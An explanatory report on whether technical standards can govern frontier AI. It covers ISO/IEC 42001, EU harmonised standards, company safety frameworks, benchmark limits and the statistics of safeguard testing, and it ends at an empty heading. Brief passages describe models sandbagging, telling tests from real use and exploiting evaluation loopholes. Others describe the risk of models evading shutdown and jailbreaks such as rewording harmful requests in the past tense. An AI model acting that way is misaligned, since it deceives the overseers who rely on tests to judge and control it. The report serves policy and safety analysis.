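# Can technical standards address the risks of frontier AI?

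## What technical standards are and how they come to bind companies

Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments have disagreed about whether technical standards can reduce the most severe risks of frontier AI. A technical standard is a written set of rules for making, testing or managing something, which a recognised organisation publishes for anyone to use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper on government bodies that test AI, follows Markus Anderljung and colleagues in defining them as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten the public.

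The worry is that a model might help someone with little laboratory training make a biological weapon, or find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid. Developers might also lose control of a model that pursues a goal of its own and works around their attempts to stop it.

Laws on the risks of frontier AI tend to be general. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to take measures against risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control. The European Commission began enforcing those duties on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Such general duties leave open which tests a company must run, how well its safeguards must perform, and who checks. At present each company largely answers these questions for itself in its published safety policy. Makers of lifts,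 boilers and electrical goods find most of their answers in technical standards. Supporters want the same for frontier AI, but critics doubt that anyone can yet write such standards well or quickly enough.

### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies whose members represent their countries. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* by Roberts and Ziosi also adopts it. Guide 2 defines a standard as a document that its drafters agree by consensus and a recognised body approves. The document provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, is meant for repeated use, and aims to achieve the best possible order in a given setting. Consensus means that no important party maintains its opposition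 on a point of substance, so it does not require unanimity.

This definition is narrow. It excludes a company's safety policy, because one firm wrote it and no recognised body approved it. It also excludes a test that is merely popular among researchers. Some scholars prefer a wider definition that includes the rules of business consortia and open-source communities. Standards bodies use a separate term, "normative document", to cover standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations, according to *Concepts, terms, definitions* from the Croatian standards body HZN.

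Standards also differ in why companies follow them. Some make products work together. Railway companies, for example, will adopt a common gauge without a regulator telling them to, because otherwise trains could not run from one company's track onto another's. Other standards limit harm to outsiders, such as a standard for filters on factory chimneys. Because the factory pays for filters that benefit the people downwind, companies usually need pressure from regulators, customers or fear for their reputation to adopt this kind of standard. Roberts and Ziosi place most standards for advanced AI in this second group, since one company's model seldom has to connect with another's.

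The legal scholar Christopher Yoo sees more commercial demand than that. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (2026), he points out that AI products increasingly come from a chain of firms, in which one supplies data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth sells the service. Each firm relies on work it did not do and wants a common way to describe and check that work. The seller at the end of the chain, which bears most of the legal liability, has the strongest reason to ask for one. Such demand works best on faults that a customer would notice. Buyers have much less reason to complain about harm to people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a biological attack.

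### Processes, outcomes and specifications

A process-based standard sets out what an organisation must do. A restaurant kitchen following one might have to record its refrigerator temperatures twice a day, name a person responsible for hygiene and review its routine after every complaint. An inspector checks the kitchen by reading its records and talking to its staff. An outcome-based standard sets a required result. For a bicycle helmet, a laboratory straps the helmet to a dummy head, drops it onto an anvil and measures the shock, which must stay below a fixed limit. An inspector checks the result by repeating the drop. Both checks can miss problems, since a kitchen with perfect records can still serve bad fish and a helmet that passes can fail in a crash unlike the test.

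For frontier AI, a process-based standard might require a developer to assess a model's dangers before release, record the findings and name the person who decides whether to release it. An outcome-based standard might require a model's safeguards to block a stated share of requests for help with weapons in a defined test. People have to agree on how to measure a safeguard's performance before they can set such a requirement, and measurement standards exist for that purpose. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* lists five kinds of standards: measurement, terminology, processes and management, product testing and performance, and interfaces. It reports that, as of 2024, standards bodies had worked mainly on AI terminology and were turning to processes and management, with more still to do on measurement and performance.

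Many standards mix the two approaches. Yoo describes an automated driving standard from the engineering association IEEE, built around seven common traffic scenarios. It lists twenty-three attributes that an examiner can verify by inspection and six that only real-world trials can demonstrate. The standards that support the EU's AI Act mix the approaches differently. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Commission's in-house researchers at the Joint Research Centre, accepts that drafters might be unable to set an accuracy threshold for every system. It says the standards should instead contain criteria by which each provider would choose a threshold and show that it was suitable. The provider would then have to meet a target it had chosen by a prescribed method.

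Standards also vary in how much detail they contain. Guide 2 describes a technical specification as a document that prescribes the technical requirements a product, process or service must fulfil. Roberts and Ziosi use the term for a more granular layer beneath the standard. Shipping containers do not need that layer: once a standard gives the dimensions and the loads that a container must bear, a factory can build one and a laboratory can test it. Advanced AI, they argue, does need it, at least for now. A standard might require a developer to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology. To run that test the same way twice, two laboratories would also need to know which questions to put, what tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how to score the answers. All of that belongs in a specification. The benchmarks of MLCommons, an industry consortium, are an existing example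 of material at this level. (Usage is not uniform. ISO itself gives the title "Technical Specification" to documents in fields where its members have not yet reached the consensus for a full standard.)

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

The AI standard that companies most often mention is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). Almost all of its requirements are process-based. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its risks, and assess how its systems affect individuals and society. It must also audit itself, report the results to top management and correct any problems. The same requirements apply to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size, from a bank with a customer chatbot to the developer of a frontier model.

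The organisation decides much of the content itself, including which of its activities the management system covers and what its objectives for AI are. It then draws up a "statement of applicability", which lists the safeguards it has chosen, called controls, and gives its reasons for including or excluding each one. An annex to the standard provides a reference list of controls, but the organisation can depart from that list if it justifies doing so.

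Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained a 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman Compliance, an audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic (2025) called the certificate independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. That description is fair, since an auditor can confirm under 42001 that the management system exists, covers the activities the company put in its scope and meets the standard's clauses. Anthropic also listed rigorous testing as an element of its system. An auditor can check that a company has a testing procedure and follows it. But the standard sets no test for dangerous abilities and no limit on the remaining risk, so the certificate does not show that any Claude model passed such a test or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

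European officials had a related difficulty finding a standard to support the AI Act. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, to have a quality management system. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match that requirement. The Joint Research Centre had already identified the reason: international standards tended to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard. CEN, one of Europe's official standards bodies, still approved the ISO/IEC text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. Its members in 34 countries must now treat it as a national standard, but that status alone does not help a company prove that it complies with the AI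 Act.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Standards bodies have no power to make a company do anything. Their documents acquire force when someone else attaches consequences to them.

Legislators can make a voluntary standard binding directly by writing it into a statute or regulation, so the regulator doesn't have to work out the technical details itself. A law can also refer to standards more loosely. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety policies, but this provision does not bind them to any particular standard.

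The European Union has an intermediate arrangement, the harmonised standard, which it has long applied to ordinary products. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe how the AI Act extends it, together with the CE mark familiar from toys and appliances, to high-risk AI. The procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies, naming the legal requirements that the standards should cover. For the AI Act it did so in May 2023, on ten subjects that run from risk management to cybersecurity.
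2. A technical committee drafts the text. Commission officials attend and comment but do not write it.
3. The standards bodies publish the finished standard.
4. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements that it covers. This is the "presumption of conformity".

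The last step shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that a provider following the standard does not comply. A provider may ignore the standard and comply in some other way, but it then has to prove that it complies. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission said that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are automatically deemed compliant.

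The first standard to complete this route for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and its citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rules it supports are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, and its duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

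Providers of frontier models already have legal duties, but the European Commission's 2023 request for standards left out the obligations on general-purpose models, as the Joint Research Centre noted. Providers can instead demonstrate compliance through a code of practice that the Commission has endorsed, though the Commission reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards.

Outside the law, the most common source of pressure to follow a standard is certification. Checking whether someone has met a standard is called conformity assessment. A company can assess itself, a customer can assess a supplier, or an independent auditor can do the assessment and issue a certificate. Companies seek certificates to reassure customers and regulators. Large buyers can also make certification a condition of contract, as big retailers have done with their suppliers, which makes the standard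 close to mandatory for a firm that needs the sale. Roberts and Ziosi expect this pressure from buyers to be weaker for AI, because the buyers of a general-purpose model are spread over every sector and few are large enough to dictate terms.

Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, so a standard agreed at ISO can become part of many countries' regulations. Article 2.4 allows a government to depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and in practice national rules still differ.

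### The main organisations

- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI. It wrote ISO/IEC 42001 and has 45 participating member countries, each with one vote.
- CEN-CENELEC is the pair of European standards bodies whose joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards for the AI Act.
- INCITS is the US standards committee for information technology, and prepares the American position for SC 42.
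- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's measurement agency and published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the office within NIST that tests advanced models. Until June 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes technical reports on safety practice, which companies can use much like standards although no formal consensus procedure lies behind them.

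## The case for frontier safety standards

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) was an early and detailed argument for standards aimed at the most capable models. Its twenty-four authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers might suspect it of favouring AI companies, and called that suspicion healthy.

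AI rules often cover a particular use, such as policing or running a power grid. Anderljung and colleagues thought the developers of frontier models should also face rules, starting before deployment. They based this view on three problems.

Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly as they add computing power and data, but a particular skill can appear abruptly, sometimes after release. For instance, users discovered that models did much better on some problems when asked to reason step by step. Researchers dispute how abrupt the jumps are, but the case for standards depends only on developers finding out about some abilities late.

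It is also hard to stop people from misusing a released model. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. The developer often lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

Finally, capabilities spread. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train and far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than build one. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers that February, users posted the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites within a week.

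A company could therefore unknowingly release a model with a dangerous ability, fail to prevent its misuse, and be unable to recall it. A regulator that supervised only the places where AI is used, such as hospitals and power stations, would act too late.

### Why enforcement depends on standards

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation: a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply.

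Compliance depends most clearly on the standards. Under one proposed option, a developer would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and would get it by showing compliance with a specified set of safety standards. Without those standards, the licensing office would have to invent criteria case by case. An authority that wanted to fine a developer would also have to name the rule the developer broke.

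Regulators can get some information without standards, for example by protecting whistleblowers. But auditors need criteria to audit against, and regulators can compare safety reports from different companies only if the companies ran similar tests.

The paper also proposed four initial standards. Developers would assess each model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably it does what its users and developer intend. Outside experts would also scrutinise the model, with enough time and access to do so thoroughly. Developers would then follow a standard protocol to make decisions about release based on the assessed risk. After release, they would watch for new information and regularly run a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months.

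The release protocol was the most concrete of these. A chatbot that could answer only school-level biology questions would need no extra restrictions. An assistant that could help create vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them might be released with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. If an assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should withhold the assistant and consider deleting it.

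These standards are mostly process-based and do not specify the tests. The field's acknowledged lack of a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities remains the main technical objection to frontier standards.

They expected companies to supply the first drafts of the standards. Developers would pilot safety practices with academics and civil society, and the best of these would become part of national and international standards, which governments could eventually make binding. They thought voluntary measures alone would probably not be enough, and that governments would have to help create and enforce the standards. But they also worried that premature rules could lock in immature practices. They urged early investment in standards and testing methods, and would have reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities.

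### Company policies as drafts of a standard

In a frontier safety framework, a company states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) dates these frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, also published a primer on such policies.

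Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a row on chemical and biological weapons that shows how the parts fit together:

1. The threshold is a description of a dangerous ability. A model crosses this one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of a known kind and use it to cause catastrophic damage.
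2. Anthropic then gathers evidence on whether its models have that ability. The early policy fixed some details of the testing, such as how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. Since October 2024 the company has relied less on tests chosen in advance, because its most accurate ones changed too often.
3. The required safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content, and limits on which trusted users can bypass them. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks and protects the model's weights against theft.

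A standards committee could keep this structure and decide the contents by consensus. The threshold would determine when a requirement applies, the safeguards would be the requirement, and the test would be one that an assessor could repeat.

Anthropic wanted others to copy its approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for risk governance that was "exportable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, says he encourages this by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and the pressure presumably works best for practices that job candidates can see and care about.

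METR has tried to make safety policies easier to copy. In 2025 it released an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* into the public domain, written as if by an imaginary developer and drawn mainly from the EU's code of practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* catalogues what the real policies share, but it also records differences. For example, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other developers.

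The policies share enough structure for outsiders to compare them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' policies against the same 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A standard could use similar criteria, though a committee would still have to agree on what counts as meeting them.

### Why Anthropic now wants common rules

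According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's policy originally committed the company to unilaterally pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Version 3.4 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that Anthropic could always revise its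 policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

This history supports the 2023 argument that voluntary measures would fall short. A company that had promised to hold itself to a fixed level of safety concluded that it could not do so alone. Version 3.4 says the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that, until governments set this up, standards bodies and auditors might review the arguments under voluntary schemes.

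Shared standards could also trigger some of Anthropic's conditional promises. The company says that if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk in its own most capable models, delaying development and release if necessary. It acknowledges in its policy that it would often lack that evidence at present. Certification to a demanding common standard could provide some of it.

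However, the same policy makes the standard harder to write. Anthropic no longer lists the controls that future capability levels will require, because it found such lists too rigid. It now prefers that a developer make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. This lets developers adopt better methods, but two competent auditors could read the same argument and disagree. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like.

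Recent events show how much a company still decides for itself. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company can treat it as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US securities regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document from the day before, the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this judgement was somewhat uncertain. Zinner notes that both judgements can be right, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

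According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had written the threshold itself, revised it twice that year, decided it had been crossed and chosen how to respond. Under a shared standard, competitors would face the same threshold and an outside assessor could check the decision.

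### Laws that refer to frameworks

Legislators have begun to build on these policies. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties, though the company still chooses much of what it promises.

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that it mapped to the California Act and the EU's code of practice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk in terms of single incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic, by contrast, addresses such legal definitions in separate compliance documents and keeps its scaling policy for the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

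A numerical definition of harm helps companies and regulators agree on which outcomes matter, but it doesn't include a method for testing whether a model could cause them. A standard could provide that method, and the California Act's disclosure rule would then require developers to explain how they use the standard. Until someone writes a standard for frontier risks, developers can cite only more general ones.

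### The US project on frontier risks

In its technical reports, the Frontier Model Forum argues that ordinary risk management may not be enough for the most severe risks, and presents frontier frameworks as additional scrutiny. Developers also have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet, which ordinary risk management seldom requires.

A formal US standard for managing frontier AI risks is in preparation. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, published a call for participants, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The standards committee INCITS is running the project, numbered 594202x and titled *Information Technology — Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. The project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and their risks to public safety and security, including new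 cyber and biological threats.

Drafting follows a consensus procedure, and the call invited participants from industry, government, academia and civil society. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, endorsed the project in the announcement. ANSI also scheduled him to moderate a July session on it, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum represents companies that the standard would cover, so its role is relevant to the wider dispute about industry influence.

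In June, INCITS was still recruiting participants, and ANSI gave no date for a draft. The announcement describes a framework for the whole life cycle of risk management, which suggests a process-based standard. Such a standard might require developers to choose their own thresholds and test for them. It would still be more specific than the all-purpose ISO/IEC 42001. A finished text could also be the basis for an American proposal to ISO and IEC.

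### What frameworks and existing standards lack

Anyone drafting a frontier safety standard can borrow from company frameworks and older risk management standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with several international standards, including ISO 31000 on risk management in general, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk and ISO 14971 on medical devices.

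The frameworks' thresholds are only loosely connected to risk. Risk standards are generally based on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In aviation, the accepted rate of catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. AI companies mostly describe a dangerous ability or scenario in words, and seldom explain how they chose the threshold or how likely the harm would be once a model crossed it. As a result, nobody can tell whether a given level for biological weapons represents the same risk as the equivalent level for cyberattacks.

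The frameworks also tend to start from a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should instead search widely for sources of harm and consider the limits of its own knowledge. If dangerous abilities arise unexpectedly, a list drawn up in advance may omit them. Meta was a partial exception among the five because it used workshops with outside experts to look for emerging risks.

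The older standards also have gaps. Ziosi and colleagues found that neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly covers reporting serious incidents, although some company frameworks do. General risk standards also rarely include triggers for deeper testing. Microsoft, for example, checks a model for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs a fuller assessment only if it finds them. The standards also don't describe many of the safeguards that AI developers use, such as filters against misuse or release in stages. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

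The paper recommends combining the two. A frontier standard should require developers to justify their thresholds and tie them to the likelihood and severity of harm. It should set out in advance the possible responses to a bad result, such as stronger safeguards, a halt to development or a decision not to release. Developers should assess the risk both before and after applying safeguards, and state how they judge the remaining risk. The standard should also specify when they must bring in outside experts. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers should do much of this work before the final training run, when it is least burdensome.

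Anthropic has since moved towards some of these recommendations. Its policy now requires regular reports that assess the risk remaining after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. But the comparison used the company's 2025 policy, which tied each safety level to a defined set of safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues counted such concrete links among the frameworks' main strengths, and Anthropic no longer specifies them for future capability levels. A committee working from the current version would have to write more of that detail itself.

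## Whether frontier risks can be measured well enough to standardise

A laboratory can fail a bicycle helmet because manufacturers and regulators accept both the drop test and the limit on how much shock may reach the head. Critics object that no comparable test exists for the most severe risks of AI, so a standards committee would have to set a limit with little basis or omit one.

Some supporters of standards accept that frontier risks are hard to measure. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, favour an American oversight body for frontier models. But in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) acknowledge that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on guidance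 from over 100 experts, finds that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

### Why test scores are hard to rely on

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. It saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses hacking challenges in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. At that pace, a standard's tests may need replacing before its next scheduled review.

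Even the highest possible score on a benchmark can be uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, covers ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires, so 65% might be the highest possible score.

Results also depend on how hard the evaluator tries. UK AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The model's performance was still improving when it reached that limit, so the score is a minimum. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open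 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than later users will. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also shift the results.

A model's score also depends on the scoring rule. Most of the hacking benchmarks that Epoch AI collected give the success rate for a single attempt, but OpenAI counts some tasks as solved if the model succeeds at least once in twelve or sixteen attempts. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts would score 20% under the first rule and about 93% under the second with twelve attempts.

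Unlike a helmet, an AI model might behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In experiments, some models have also performed worse in a test than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests before release could therefore miss a dangerous ability. Publishing the exact test in a standard could make this worse, because the questions could end up in the training data for later models.

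A model can change after it passes its tests, since its developer may retrain it, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power on each answer. The EU's code of practice asks developers to add a safety margin for later improvements, for abilities that the tests failed to draw out, and for safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often have no such margin.

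Finally, aviation standards limit the probability of catastrophic failure, but a benchmark score doesn't give a probability of harm. To estimate the risk of AI-assisted ransomware attacks that way, an analyst would need to know how many criminal groups would try, which steps the model makes easier, how often the attacks would then succeed, and how much damage they would do. Of these, a benchmark measures only which steps the model makes easier, and only in part. Researchers have begun to estimate all four and have built nine such risk models for cyberattacks. They have much less data for loss of control, which has no relevant history.

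Many developers avoid the problem by reporting marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. But they choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is only slightly riskier than the last, they can all pass while total risk keeps growing.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy think tank IAPS, urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on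 Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model and the role of humans in the results was unclear. Critics thought the podcast host Rob Wiblin had been too alarmist, and he replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was at 50/50.

Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement to the model version and benchmarks used in comparisons. Some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. That was true of an early version of Mythos Preview, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks were also close to saturated, so a stronger model could score only slightly higher.

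Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. These figures support Anthropic's claim about exploits but leave the size of the jump uncertain. If a standard required extra safeguards for any model six months ahead of the trend, this evidence would not be enough to determine whether Mythos Preview qualified.

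The claim about finding flaws is harder to judge because Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for that skill. It looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 organisations recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a much better model or much more searching. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

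The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the library and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview and its predecessors were all very good at finding flaws, and that the new model probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

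A detailed specification could have prevented some of this confusion by fixing the model version and the budget, but it would not have shown what the model could do against a well-defended target. UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It plans to build harder simulations that include defences.

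### What 300 blocked attacks would prove

Suppose an evaluator tries 300 attacks on a model's safeguards and the safeguards block all of them. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, even if it is actually far lower.

Suppose the rate really is 1% and an attacker also makes 300 attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is the same 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system can therefore pass every test and still be very likely to fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

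A committee might decide that an attacker with 300 attempts should have at most a 5% chance of getting through. The safeguards would then have to fail on fewer than about one in 5,800 attempts. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need to run roughly 17,500 attacks and have none succeed. A pass mark therefore has to state the number of test attacks, and it depends on an assumption about how many attempts a real attacker would get.

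The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the test attacks resemble the real ones. Three hundred rewordings of one jailbreak are closer to a single test than to 300. Real attackers learn from each refusal, which improves their chances. They can also be numerous. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

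Other factors favour the developer. A company can close an account after a few suspicious requests, and one leaked answer may provide only a small part of what someone needs to build a weapon. A standard could therefore limit both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of attempts, for instance by requiring developers to monitor accounts.

### One requirement written in two ways

Measurement problems affect process-based and outcome-based standards differently. Consider two versions of a requirement on biological misuse, both invented for this comparison:

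- **Process form:** Before release, the developer shall assess whether the model could significantly help a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. It shall record its methods and results, adopt safeguards suited to the risk, and name the executive who approves the release.
- **Outcome form:** Before release, the model's safeguards shall block at least 999 of every 1,000 attacks in a specified test set, with the tools and number of attempts that the specification allows.

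A company could follow a process standard and still release an unsafe model. For example, it might test the model with a short multiple-choice quiz, allowing no web search and only one attempt at each question. If the model did badly, the company could record a low risk, add a light filter and have an executive sign the release. An auditor would find every document in order, even though the same model, with better tools and more time, might guide a beginner through the difficult steps of a dangerous task.

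The outcome form would catch that company if its filter failed the test. But a company that obtained the test set could train its filter to recognise those attacks and little else. It could also block every question about viruses. Unless the standard also tested harmless requests, this filter would score highly while making the model useless to vaccine researchers.

The test would also become outdated as attackers found new methods. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A model could have passed a test set written before that discovery and still been vulnerable to this simple rewording.

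Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than "snapshots" of one model's score on one benchmark at one time. A snapshot may no longer apply once the model changes, so a good procedure requires the developer to test it again. They also want any standards body to say plainly that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence, and to revise its methods regularly. Process standards can also require developers to search for dangers that nobody yet knows how to test.

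This is a good argument for starting with processes, but monitoring does not remove the need for measurement, because someone still has to decide which signals count as a failure. Monitoring users also begins only after release, which may be too late if the first failure helps someone make a weapon. It works poorly for models whose weights the developer has published, because people can modify and run them where the developer cannot observe it.

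A process standard can, however, set stricter requirements for evidence. It could require developers to test with the tools and number of attempts that real users will have, report an upper bound on the failure rate, and repeat the tests after each significant change. A company that tested its model with a multiple-choice quiz would fail the first requirement. Developers might still choose their own acceptable failure rate, but outsiders could see the choice and challenge it.

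Outcome tests are also more useful for revealing danger than for ruling it out. Mythos Preview proved that it could finish the simulated network attack by doing so three times. Ten failures would have proved much less, since a larger budget or better tools might have changed the result. A standard could reasonably require stronger safeguards for any model that passes a test of dangerous ability, but it should require much more evidence before exempting a model that fails one.

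### Guidance and testing standards

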